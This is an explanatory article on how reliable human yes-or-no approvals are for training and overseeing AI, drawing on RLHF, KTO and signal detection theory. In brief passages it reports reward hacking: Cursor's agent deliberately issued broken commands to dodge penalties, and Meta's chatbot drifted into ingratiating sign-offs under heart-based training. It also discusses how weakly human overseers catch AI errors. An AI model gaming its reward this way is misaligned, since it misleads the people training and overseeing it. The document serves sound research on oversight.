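# How reliable are human approve-or-reject judgments for training AI systems?

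## How approve-or-reject judgments are collected and used in training

An approval signal is a person's yes-or-no judgment of a single AI output or action, which a developer uses to train or oversee the system. Thumbs-up buttons, "acceptable" labels and clicks on "approve" produce approval signals. The reviewer is the person who gives the judgment, who may be a paid rater, an ordinary user, a trainer, or a programmer supervising a coding agent.

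Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers collect people's judgments instead, and that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The method in the book's title, RLHF, trains a language model on those judgments.

A reviewer may reject an output because it falls below the developer's standard, but a reviewer who is tired, hurried or hard to please may also reject a sound output. The training software receives only the label, which is the same in both cases.

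### Four sources of approval signals

Paid raters mark each output in a queue as acceptable or not, following written guidelines. Developers usually buy this labour from data vendors. According to Lambert, the buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor then delivers data in weekly batches, typically over about six weeks. A contract of around $500,000 is considered small. Raters under these contracts choose between answers more often than they grade a single answer. When they do grade single answers, developers often keep the grades as supplementary information and train on the comparisons.

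Users judge outputs without pay and only when they choose to. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, studied Meta's chatbot, where users can press and hold an answer to add a heart. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. The hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the AI, and users often gave them to end a chat warmly. Developers do use such feedback in training. For example, OpenAI used thumbs data in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in 2025. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, one thumbs-up or thumbs-down may allow the entire conversation to be used for training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* sets similar terms for business customers and allows the conversation to be stored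 for up to five years.

In the usual laboratory setup, a human trainer watches a robot or a simulated character, presses one key to reward what it has just done and another to punish it, and sees its behaviour change during the session. Cursor, a code editor, does something similar on a far larger scale. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company turns each accepted or rejected code suggestion into a reward for the model that made it. That model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs one and a half to two hours to release a new version and gather reactions to it. But the users who supply these rewards are trying to finish their own code and have no particular wish to teach the model.

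Developers who use coding agents also approve actions before the agent carries them out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before running a command or modifying a file, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the code an agent writes for sensitive operations, such as database writes, and pauses execution if it finds one until someone approves. This kind of human approval is becoming less common. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts, and since August 2026 a classifier (a model that screens each action) has made these decisions by default on most paid plans.

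Rater labels, thumbs ratings and trainer rewards can all serve directly as training data. A permission click is a form of oversight that allows or blocks an agent's action, even if nobody records it. The click can later become training data if a log includes both the decision and the action the agent proposed, since a model can't learn from a "yes" alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a log that records both for accountability.

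The provider must also have the right to use the log. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April GitHub would train its models on individual account holders' interactions with its Copilot assistant, including the suggestions they accepted or modified and their thumbs ratings, unless they opted out. Business accounts are exempt. "Interactions" seems broad enough to include approvals of an agent's actions, though GitHub does not list them. Cursor does not need explicit verdicts to train its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe turning users' responses into reward signals and releasing a retrained version as often as every five hours.

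### Single judgments and comparisons

Most published work on RLHF uses comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The standard model of such choices, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

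The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Because only the difference counts, the winning answer need not be good. Lambert points out that a model can learn from the choice between two answers even when both are wrong.

To approve or reject an answer, a reviewer must decide how good is good enough, which a comparison between two answers doesn't require. Two reviewers who rank every pair of answers identically may still set that threshold in different places, and their labels will then disagree. When a reviewer compares two answers, their general severity affects both and largely cancels out, which is why psychologists use forced choice to counter response bias.

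Single judgments are still attractive, mainly because they are easy to collect and plentiful. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, observe that companies have trouble collecting comparisons inside real products because users would have to read and weigh several responses, whereas users click on or like single responses in the ordinary course of use. When an agent proposes a command, the programmer usually sees only that command and answers yes or no.

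### From labels to a reward model

One way to train on approval signals is to build a reward model, a second model that scores outputs and so extends a limited stock of human judgments to outputs that no reviewer has seen. Write $a_i = 1$ if the reviewer approved output $i$ and $a_i = 0$ if not, and let $p_i$ be the reward model's estimate of the chance of approval. Training adjusts the reward model to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

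$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a_i \log p_i + (1-a_i)\log(1-p_i)\big)$$

Only one of the two terms is nonzero for each label. When the reward model estimates a 0.9 chance of approval, the output adds about 0.11 to the sum if the reviewer approved it and about 2.30 if the reviewer rejected it. Confident mistakes therefore increase the loss sharply. The loss is lowest when the estimates match the actual frequencies. For example, if reviewers approve 70 of 100 similar outputs, the best estimate is 0.7.

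That estimate is the chance that a reviewer approves, which can differ from the chance that the output is sound. Pan and colleagues give the relation between the two:

$$P(\text{approved}) = (1 - \mu - \nu)\,P(\text{sound}) + \nu$$

Here $\mu$ is the rate at which reviewers reject sound outputs (false rejections), and $\nu$ is the rate at which they approve faulty ones (false approvals). If reviewers approve 30% of faulty outputs of some kind, a reward model that fits their labels perfectly will give a score of 0.3 to an output of that kind that is certainly faulty, whereas a perfect judge would give it 0.

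Developers also have to decide how to treat missing judgments. Han and colleagues counted every message without a heart as a 0, so their negative examples include answers that users disliked, liked in silence, or didn't think about. Because hearts were so rare, they also raised the share of positive examples to 10% of a training set of one million. Cursor at first left out cases in which its agent had issued a malformed command. According to Jackson and colleagues, the agent then learned to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, since those cases never brought a penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting these cases as negative examples.

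A second stage of training then teaches the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher. This stage usually subtracts a penalty from the score if the main model moves too far from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ.

Cursor trains its code-completion model without a reward model, using each user's decision to accept or reject a suggestion directly as the reward. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues give, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so showing one is better than showing nothing only when $p$ is above 0.25. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than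 its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) also trains the main model on yes-or-no labels without a separate reward model. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) bases the method on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. In that theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point, and they weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

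KTO compares the model in training with the reference model, which is the same model as it stood before this stage. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, let $q_\theta$ be the probability that the model in training gives to $y$, and $q_{\text{ref}}$ the probability that the reference model gives to it. The implied reward is

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{q_\theta}{q_{\text{ref}}}$$

This number is positive if training has made the output more likely and negative if it has made the output less likely. The loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$ over all labelled outputs, where

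$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

and $\lambda_y$ stands for $\lambda_D$ or $\lambda_U$, according to the label. An approved output counts as desirable and a rejected one as undesirable.

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the two models, which measures how far training has moved the model overall. An approved output lowers the loss only to the extent that its reward rises above $z_0$, so a crude, general shift that makes approved outputs more likely also raises $z_0$, without lowering the loss. Because computing $z_0$ exactly would be slow, Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing each prompt in a small batch with the output that belongs to another prompt, averaging the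 implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero.

The constant $\beta$, often 0.1, sets how quickly the value levels off. If an approved output has $r_\theta = 2$, training has made it about seven times as likely. With $z_0 = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights at 1, its loss is $1 - \sigma(0.15)$, or about 0.46. If the reviewer had rejected the same output, the loss would be about 0.54, and training would lower the output's probability.

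Because $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, an output whose implied reward is very far from $z_0$ has almost no effect on training. This gives some protection against wrong labels, because an approval may have been a mistake if training has made the approved output extremely unlikely. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the same flattening can also keep KTO from learning from correct labels on difficult cases.

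The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much approvals and rejections count. Both are 1 by default. When there are many more labels of one kind than the other, the paper recommends choosing weights so that $\lambda_D n_D / \lambda_U n_U$ falls between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. Where avoiding bad outputs matters most, as in preventing toxic language, it suggests a ratio below 1. In a log with 97 approvals for every 3 rejections, the 1-to-1.5 range gives each rejection between about 22 and 32 times the weight of an approval, so a single careless rejection would count for a lot. The weights correct for the number of labels of each kind but not for wrong labels.

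In the paper's experiments, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that learns from pairs of outputs, on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. It could also match DPO after the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples. But they made their yes-or-no labels by splitting up existing comparisons and assuming that each winner was desirable and each loser undesirable, which they describe as naive. In one check they kept a single output per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, and KTO still outperformed DPO, though the margins of error overlap. None of these experiments tested KTO on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from real users.

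KTO is still in use in 2026, often on labels that do not come from reviewers. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Bathys*, used it to train two web-search agents. They counted complete search records with well-supported answers as desirable, and wrong answers, timeouts and needless searching as undesirable. The records came from earlier training runs and from contrasts between stronger and weaker searches. KTO gave better results than DPO on material from the same pool, but the two methods used that material in different forms, so the loss function may not explain the difference. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) labels programs by whether they pass or fail. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) converts numerical scores for helpfulness, factuality and conciseness into yes-or-no labels, and discards more than 96% of the candidates because their scores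 are middling or inconsistent. Because these labels are cleaner than clicks from people in a hurry, KTO's success with them is only weak evidence that it works on such clicks.

### Reliability and validity

A judgment is reliable if the same reviewer gives the same answer on seeing the same output again, and other reviewers give that answer too. It is valid if the answer is right by the standard that the developer cares about. Inconsistent answers cannot all be right, so poor reliability limits validity. Good reliability does not guarantee validity, because reviewers can agree on a wrong answer.

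Han and colleagues used their reward model to score ten versions of Meta's chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and compared the average scores with how often live users gave hearts. The correlation was 0.95, so users as a group reacted consistently enough for the researchers to predict their reactions. This does not show that one user would react the same way twice.

The same signal was systematically biased as a measure of whether an answer was sound. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so the reward model scored some valid refusals too low. Filtering the training data barely helped. Collecting more hearts would not have helped either, since the additional users would have had the same bias. When the researchers trained the chatbot too hard on this score, it began ending its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

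The hearts may be good enough for predicting whether users return. Users whose first-day feedback had a ten-percentage-point higher share of hearts had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. A team therefore has some reason to trust the hearts if it wants users to return, but not if it wants correct refusals.

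## Separating a reviewer's accuracy from a reviewer's leaning

A reviewer who approves a faulty answer may have missed the fault, or may have had a doubt and let it pass. Reviewers who miss faults need more time, knowledge or information, while those who let doubts pass may only need a clearer instruction about how much doubt is enough to reject an answer. Researchers can use signal detection theory to distinguish the two, which they can't do from the approval rate or the percentage of correct judgments.

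Signal detection theory dates from the early 1950s, when mathematicians and engineers were studying how to pick signals out of noisy communication channels. Psychologists adopted it for experiments on faint sounds and lights, and researchers have since applied it to airport baggage screeners and doctors reading medical images.

### Evidence and a cut-off

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the model with the example of a person on a foggy street who hears what may be footsteps, sees a vague outline, smells a trace of perfume, and has to decide whether someone is coming. The theory assumes that the person combines all these clues into one number, the strength of the evidence. A reviewer reading a code patch might likewise combine an unfamiliar function name, a missing test and an oddly confident comment into a single number $x$, the strength of the evidence for a fault.

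This evidence is noisy because some sound outputs look suspicious and some faulty ones look clean. In the standard model, the values of $x$ form two bell curves (normal distributions) of equal width, one for sound outputs and one, further to the right, for faulty outputs. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the reviewer can only guess, while at d′ = 4 they barely overlap.

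The reviewer also has a cut-off, the criterion $c$, and rejects every output whose evidence exceeds it. If zero lies halfway between the peaks, the sound outputs centre on −d′/2 and the faulty ones on +d′/2. A reviewer with $c = 0$ makes both kinds of error at the same rate. A reviewer with a positive $c$ is lenient and needs more evidence before rejecting, while one with a negative $c$ is strict.

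There are four possible outcomes:

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Output is faulty | Hit | False approval |
| Output is sound | False rejection | Correct approval |

The hit rate $H$ is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer rejects, and the false-rejection rate $F$ is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects. The other two rates are $1-H$ and $1-F$, so these two numbers hold all the information. In the model, each is the area under one of the curves to the right of the cut-off:

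$$H = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad F = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

Here $\Phi(s)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of $s$. Its inverse, $z$, turns a share back into a position on the curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.95) \approx 1.64$. Applying $z$ to both equations gives $z(H) = d'/2 - c$ and $z(F) = -d'/2 - c$. Subtracting one from the other leaves d′, and adding them leaves $-2c$:

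$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

To use these formulas, a developer needs a reviewer's judgments on some outputs known to be faulty and some known to be sound. If the reviewer catches every fault in the sample, $H$ is 1 and $z(H)$ is infinite. Landy describes the common fix of adding half a judgment to each of the four cells before calculating the rates.

Published values of $c$ are not always directly comparable, because researchers place the zero differently. Landy measures $c$ from the peak of the no-signal curve, so his values are larger by d′/2. In studies where "yes" means "this answer is correct", the sign is reversed.

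### Two reviewers with the same d′

Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs. Reviewer A rejects 60 faulty outputs and 5 sound ones, while Reviewer B rejects 95 faulty outputs and 40 sound ones. For A, $z(0.60) = 0.25$ and $z(0.05) = -1.64$, which gives a d′ of about 1.90 and a $c$ of +0.70. For B, $z(0.95) = 1.64$ and $z(0.40) = -0.25$, which gives the same d′ and a $c$ of −0.70.

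Each reviewer judges 155 of the 200 outputs correctly, or 77.5%. They are equally good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, and differ only in how much evidence they want before rejecting. Sampling error for a test of this size is about ±0.5 on d′ and ±0.25 on $c$ (95% intervals), so the difference in leaning is much larger than chance would explain. However, two reviewers whose true d′ values were 1.7 and 2.1 could easily have produced the same results.

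In most real queues, faults are less common. If 5% of 2,000 outputs are faulty and both reviewers reject faulty and sound outputs at the same rates as before, A rejects 60 of the 100 faulty outputs and 95 of the 1,900 sound ones, and is right about 93% of the time. B rejects 95 faulty outputs and 760 sound ones, and is right about 62% of the time. A is now far more accurate. But A's 1,845 approvals include 40 faulty outputs, or 2.2%, while B's 1,145 approvals include only 5, or 0.4%. A developer who wants a clean set of approved examples would prefer B's labels, even though B rejects 40% of the sound outputs.

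### The best cut-off

Which reviewer has the better criterion depends on how common faults are and on how much each kind of error costs. The model gives an exact answer. At evidence level $x$, the height of the faulty curve divided by the height of the sound curve is the likelihood ratio, and for two bell curves of equal width it simplifies to $e^{d'x}$. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, the share of outputs that are faulty. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this particular output is faulty are

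$$\frac{P(\text{faulty} \mid x)}{P(\text{sound} \mid x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\, e^{d'x}$$

Let $K_A$ be the cost of a false approval and $K_R$ the cost of a false rejection. Rejecting is the better choice when the odds of a fault exceed $K_R/K_A$. Taking logarithms and solving for $x$ gives the best cut-off:

$$c^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\left[\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} + \ln\frac{K_R}{K_A}\right]$$

The best criterion is more lenient when faults are rare and stricter when false approvals are more harmful. Both conditions apply to Landy's example of a baggage screener, who almost never sees a bomb but must not miss one.

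At 5% prevalence and equal costs, the second term is zero and the first is $\ln 19$, or about 2.94. With a d′ of 1.90, the best criterion is about 1.55, which is much more lenient than A's. A reviewer who adopts it rejects only 27% of faulty outputs. This still maximises accuracy because sound outputs are 19 times as common, so a mildly suspicious output is more likely to be sound than faulty. A reviewer who lets most faults through therefore isn't necessarily careless. However, a reviewer using this criterion is right 95.8% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 95% they would get by approving everything unread.

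False approvals and false rejections often do unequal harm. At the same prevalence, A's criterion is best if a false approval does about 5 times as much harm as a false rejection, and B's is best if it does about 71 times as much. In the queue of 2,000, B catches 35 more faults than A and makes 665 more false rejections, so B's errors do less total harm if one false approval does more harm than 19 false rejections. Approving a command that deletes a customer's data could easily do more harm than 71 needless interruptions, but approving one dull answer among a million training examples could not.

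Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* to design tests of how well job candidates work with an AI assistant. They describe over-reliance on the AI as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. They also warn that scoring candidates only on the errors they catch rewards suspicion, because a candidate who rejects everything gets full marks.

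The formula describes what a reviewer should do. According to Landy, people who know that faults are rare or costly usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

### The ROC curve

If a reviewer with a fixed d′ moves gradually from very lenient to very strict, both $H$ and $F$ rise from 0 to 1. Plotting $H$ against $F$ along the way gives a curve known as the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. A and B are two points on the same curve:

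| Criterion | Faulty outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Accuracy, 50% faulty | Accuracy, 5% faulty | Faulty share of approvals, 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.70 (B) | 95% | 40% | 77.5% | 62% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 83% | 17% | 83% | 83% | 1.1% |
| +0.70 (A) | 60% | 5% | 77.5% | 93% | 2.2% |
| +1.55 | 27% | 0.6% | 63% | 96% | 3.7% |

A more sensitive reviewer has a different curve, closer to the top left corner, where $H$ is 1 and $F$ is 0. Training or better information can move a reviewer to a higher curve, while an instruction such as "reject if in doubt" moves the reviewer along their current curve.

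The area under the curve summarises sensitivity in one number between 0.5 (guessing) and 1 (perfect). It is the chance that a reviewer shown one faulty and one sound output side by side would correctly pick the faulty one. For A and B it is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, or about 91%. This is much higher than their 77.5% accuracy on single outputs, partly because a comparison offers two pieces of evidence and partly because their leanings would no longer matter. However, comparisons can have their own bias, since people often favour the output in one position over the other.

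A researcher can trace the whole curve by asking reviewers for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no. Landy explains that a five-step scale gives four points on the curve. The researcher first counts only the most confident "faulty" ratings as rejections, then adds the next step down, and so on.

*EduPanel* (2026) applied this method to experts checking an AI system that rates teaching videos. The experts indicated how far they agreed with the system's ratings, some of which contained planted errors. The area under the curve was 0.77, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 in the equal-width model. This may understate what a typical expert can do, because the researchers pooled responses from experts who probably used the agreement scale differently. The experts detected 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors, as one would expect if larger errors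 provide more evidence.

The experts did not always act on the errors they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI had a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Their revisions alone would suggest that they could barely tell the difference, but their agreement ratings showed that they could. When a developer records only a reviewer's final action, the d′ calculated from that record reflects the whole process, including any reluctance to act.

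### Curves of unequal width

The two bell curves need not have the same width. Faulty outputs range from the absurd to the barely wrong, so the evidence may well vary more among them than among sound outputs. Researchers check this by plotting $z(H)$ against $z(F)$. The points should fall on a straight line whose slope is the width of the sound curve divided by the width of the faulty one. The slope is 1 if the widths are equal and below 1 if the faulty curve is wider. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) gives a slope of about 0.80 as typical of human recognition-memory experiments, in which people say whether they have seen an item before.

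If the slope were 0.80, B would be a better judge than A, even though the standard formula gives both the same d′. The distance between the peaks, in units of the sound curve's width, would be about 1.96 for A and 2.31 for B. The calculated d′ would also change if a reviewer became more lenient but their sensitivity stayed the same. For example, with peaks 2 units apart and a slope of 0.80, moving the cut-off from 0.5 to 2 units above the sound peak raises the calculated d′ from 1.7 to 2.0.

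Unequal widths also make the two curves cross twice, so an ideal reviewer would reject even outputs with extraordinarily little evidence of a fault. In this example, the second crossing is about eight standard deviations below the peak for sound outputs, and no reviewer would ever encounter such an output.

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by reporting the area under a measured ROC curve, which doesn't depend on the shape of the distributions. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* uses this method with written conspiracy claims, which participants rated for truth on a ten-point scale. The researchers used the area to measure how well each person separated verified claims from unverified ones, and separately measured the general tendency to believe or disbelieve.

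### What an approval rate leaves open

Most developers know what share of outputs their reviewers approve, and little else. In terms of the model,

$$\text{approval rate} = 1 - \big[\pi H + (1-\pi)F\big]$$

A reviewer's overall approval rate depends on three unknowns: the share of outputs that are faulty, how often the reviewer approves good outputs, and how often the reviewer approves faulty ones. The overall rate alone therefore can't distinguish a strict reviewer who sees few faulty outputs from a lenient one who sees many. Reviewer B, who is strict, approves 57% of outputs when 5% are faulty, and Reviewer A, who is lenient, would approve the same percentage if 69% were faulty.

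Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, but that rate alone doesn't show how well they distinguished faulty actions from sound ones. Users who rejected 3% of prompts at random would produce the same rate, whatever the agent proposed. Perfect reviewers would also produce it if exactly 3% of the proposed actions were faulty. If 10% were faulty, users would produce it by stopping about a fifth of the faulty actions and rejecting 1% of the sound ones.

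An experiment on answers attributed to ChatGPT shows how a change in the approval rate can mislead. Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, showed 103 people 30 short problems, each with an answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Some were simple sums with correct answers. Others had a tempting wrong answer, like the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together and the bat costs €1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. The researchers had prepared every answer in advance and labelled half "ChatGPT" and half "Computer".

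Participants accepted 68.0% of the answers labelled "ChatGPT" and 63.4% of those labelled "Computer". The difference was clearest on the simple sums, where accepting was correct, so it doesn't necessarily reflect uncritical trust in ChatGPT. On the tempting problems, d′ was close to zero under both labels, and neither d′ nor $c$ differed significantly between the labels. The experiment can't rule out a small shift in leaning, because each person judged only ten tempting problems per label, five with a correct answer and five with a wrong one, which gives a very rough estimate of $c$.

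### Applying the theory to human oversight

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for using signal detection theory wherever people supervise AI in high-risk settings. Laws and guidelines worldwide call for effective oversight, which the authors take to mean oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using the system. They argue that this depends on people detecting errors, meaning inaccurate or unfair outputs. To improve detection, an organisation has to know whether its overseers can't recognise errors or recognise them but don't report them. Langer and colleagues list features of the task, the system and the person that may affect sensitivity, response bias or both.

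Langer and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and it is easiest to accept for inaccurate outputs. If a system labels a scan as healthy and the patient turns out to be ill, the output was faulty. For unfair outputs, they acknowledge that somebody must first choose a standard of fairness. The same reviewer can have a high d′ by one standard and a low d′ by another. Many approvals of AI outputs have this problem because there is no agreed answer to check them against.

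A later experiment by some of the same researchers shows what is lost when accuracy and leaning are not separated. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the system's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, and only 12.5% of them mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable.

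Half of the participants classified each recording on their own before seeing the AI's recommendation. The accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly, so the participants could hear the difference between the sounds as well as before. The problem arose when they combined what they heard with the AI's recommendation. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so the 58% is only a hit rate, the share of faulty recommendations that participants overrode. Someone who contradicted the AI every time would have scored 100%. Because the block had no correct recommendations, there is no false-rejection rate, and d′ and $c$ can't be calculated.

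Studies that include both correct and incorrect outputs can test whether a change in working conditions helps. In two online experiments, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023) used signal detection theory to study people checking information that an AI system had extracted. What participants learned before the task and how the information was laid out during it both affected how well they detected errors.

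### Complex text and a single dimension of evidence

Faint tones differ mainly in loudness, but an AI answer can be wrong, unsafe, incomplete or rude, and a reviewer may check for each of these separately. A single number $x$ may not be able to represent all of these qualities, and if it can't, d′ may not be meaningful.

Even when the output is complex, the theory requires only that the reviewer's decision depend on a single overall strength of evidence. An ideal reviewer loses nothing by deciding this way, because the likelihood ratio is a single number that contains everything relevant to the choice, however many clues went into it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe human monitoring similarly in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. In their account, overseers look for cues, such as a broken rule or a result that conflicts with an outside benchmark, and weigh them until the evidence is strong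 enough to justify stepping in.

Real reviewers do seem to reduce complex outputs to an overall impression, but sometimes to the wrong one. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbot answers reduced a detailed scoring scheme to simpler impressions and had personal thresholds for what was good enough. They also tended to rate dense answers with many references as better, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. In the model, both this tendency and simple inconsistency appear as low sensitivity, but averaging several reviewers would correct only the inconsistency.

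Measuring the text as well as the judgments can show what reviewers respond to. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) calculated d′ and $c$ for judges telling human answers from AI ones. It also measured each answer for the features that the judges had mentioned in their explanations, including length, typing errors and redundancy.

A single d′ also averages over different kinds of fault. Suppose that reviewer A's 100 faulty outputs consisted of 50 factual errors, of which A caught 45, and 50 security holes, of which A caught 15. The overall hit rate is still 60%. But with 5% false rejections, A's d′ is about 2.9 for factual errors and 1.1 for security holes. If next month's faults are all security holes, A will catch only 30% of them, even if A's performance on each kind of fault stays the same. A developer can calculate a separate hit rate for each kind of fault and compare each with the same false-rejection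 rate, as psychologists do with signals of different strengths.

Hits can also be accidental, as when a suspicious reviewer rejects a faulty answer because of its tone and never notices the mistake. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which used language models as overseers, therefore also recorded "right-reason hits", in which the overseer rejected a faulty recommendation and named the criterion it violated. Human reviewers could give reasons too, though it would slow them down.

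Some faults may provide no graded evidence. For example, a reviewer either knows that a quoted court case doesn't exist or has no idea. Threshold models describe a reviewer who either detects a fault or doesn't, and who can only become stricter by rejecting some of the remaining outputs at random. If A were such a reviewer and became strict enough to reject 40% of sound outputs, A would catch about 75% of the faulty ones, whereas the bell-curve model from signal detection theory predicts 95%. On an ROC plot, the threshold model gives straight lines instead of the bell-curve model's smooth arc.

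The most direct test of the theory is to change a judge's leaning and see whether d′ stays the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this with language models that had to decide whether a text was written by a person or by an AI. The models were told that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. In 24 of 72 comparisons, a model gave almost the same answer to every text, which left no room to measure a shift. In the 14 comparisons without such extreme answering in any condition, the criterion shifted reliably every time, while d′ changed reliably in only 3 and by 0.10 on average. This is good evidence that the criterion can shift with little change in d′ when whole texts are judged, at least when the judge is a language model. An equivalent experiment on people would have the same reviewers judge comparable sets of AI outputs under lenient and strict instructions. Fabio and colleagues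 came closest, but they changed only the label on the answers, and d′ was already near zero, so it had little room to fall.

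## What an approval can be right or wrong about

A developer must know which outputs are faulty to count hits and false approvals, but often nobody has settled this. An approval can be judged by four standards, which can conflict: whether the answer is true, whether it follows the developer's written policy, whether most experts would accept it, and whether the reviewer would still approve it after thinking it over.

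### Four standards and three answers

Suppose a reviewer sees three chatbot answers. The first gives 398 as the product of 17 and 24. The second recommends tea to a user with a cough. The third agrees with a user who says that anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person.

| Standard | 17 × 24 = 398 | Tea for a cough | Agreeing about insurrection leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | Faulty, since the product is 408 | Shows whether tea soothes a cough, but not whether the chatbot should have asked about other symptoms | Little help, since "good person" is a value judgment |
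| Written policy | Faulty under a rule about accuracy, sound under a rule only about harm | Depends on whether the policy counts tea as medical advice | Faulty if the policy forbids taking sides |
| Expert consensus | Not needed | Useful, but doctors may split | Nobody is a recognised expert on this |
| Reviewer's considered judgment | Faulty, once the reviewer does the sum | Depends on how cautious the reviewer wants chatbots to be | Depends on the reviewer's values |

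The sum has a clear answer, but reviewers still have to work it out. Participants in the experiment by Fabio and colleagues often failed to do so on problems with a tempting wrong answer.

A written policy can determine whether an approval is right when facts can't, if it is detailed enough. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, note that most published definitions of harmful content are a sentence or two long and leave edge cases open. Their own definition of harassment is over 300 lines long. They argue that people can't keep that much in mind and fall back on intuition. Three annotators used the full definitions to label 392 conversations for harmful intent. They were not unanimous on 2.3% for hate speech, 4.3% for harassment and 30.1% for non-violent crime, a category that ranges from copyright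 infringement to drug manufacturing. For three language models given the same definitions, the rates were 1.4% for hate speech, 3.8% for harassment and 8.4% for non-violent crime.

Reviewers can also follow a policy consistently and still produce useless labels. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts an earlier study of television violence in which the coders agreed very well, but the coding scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime series full of fights.

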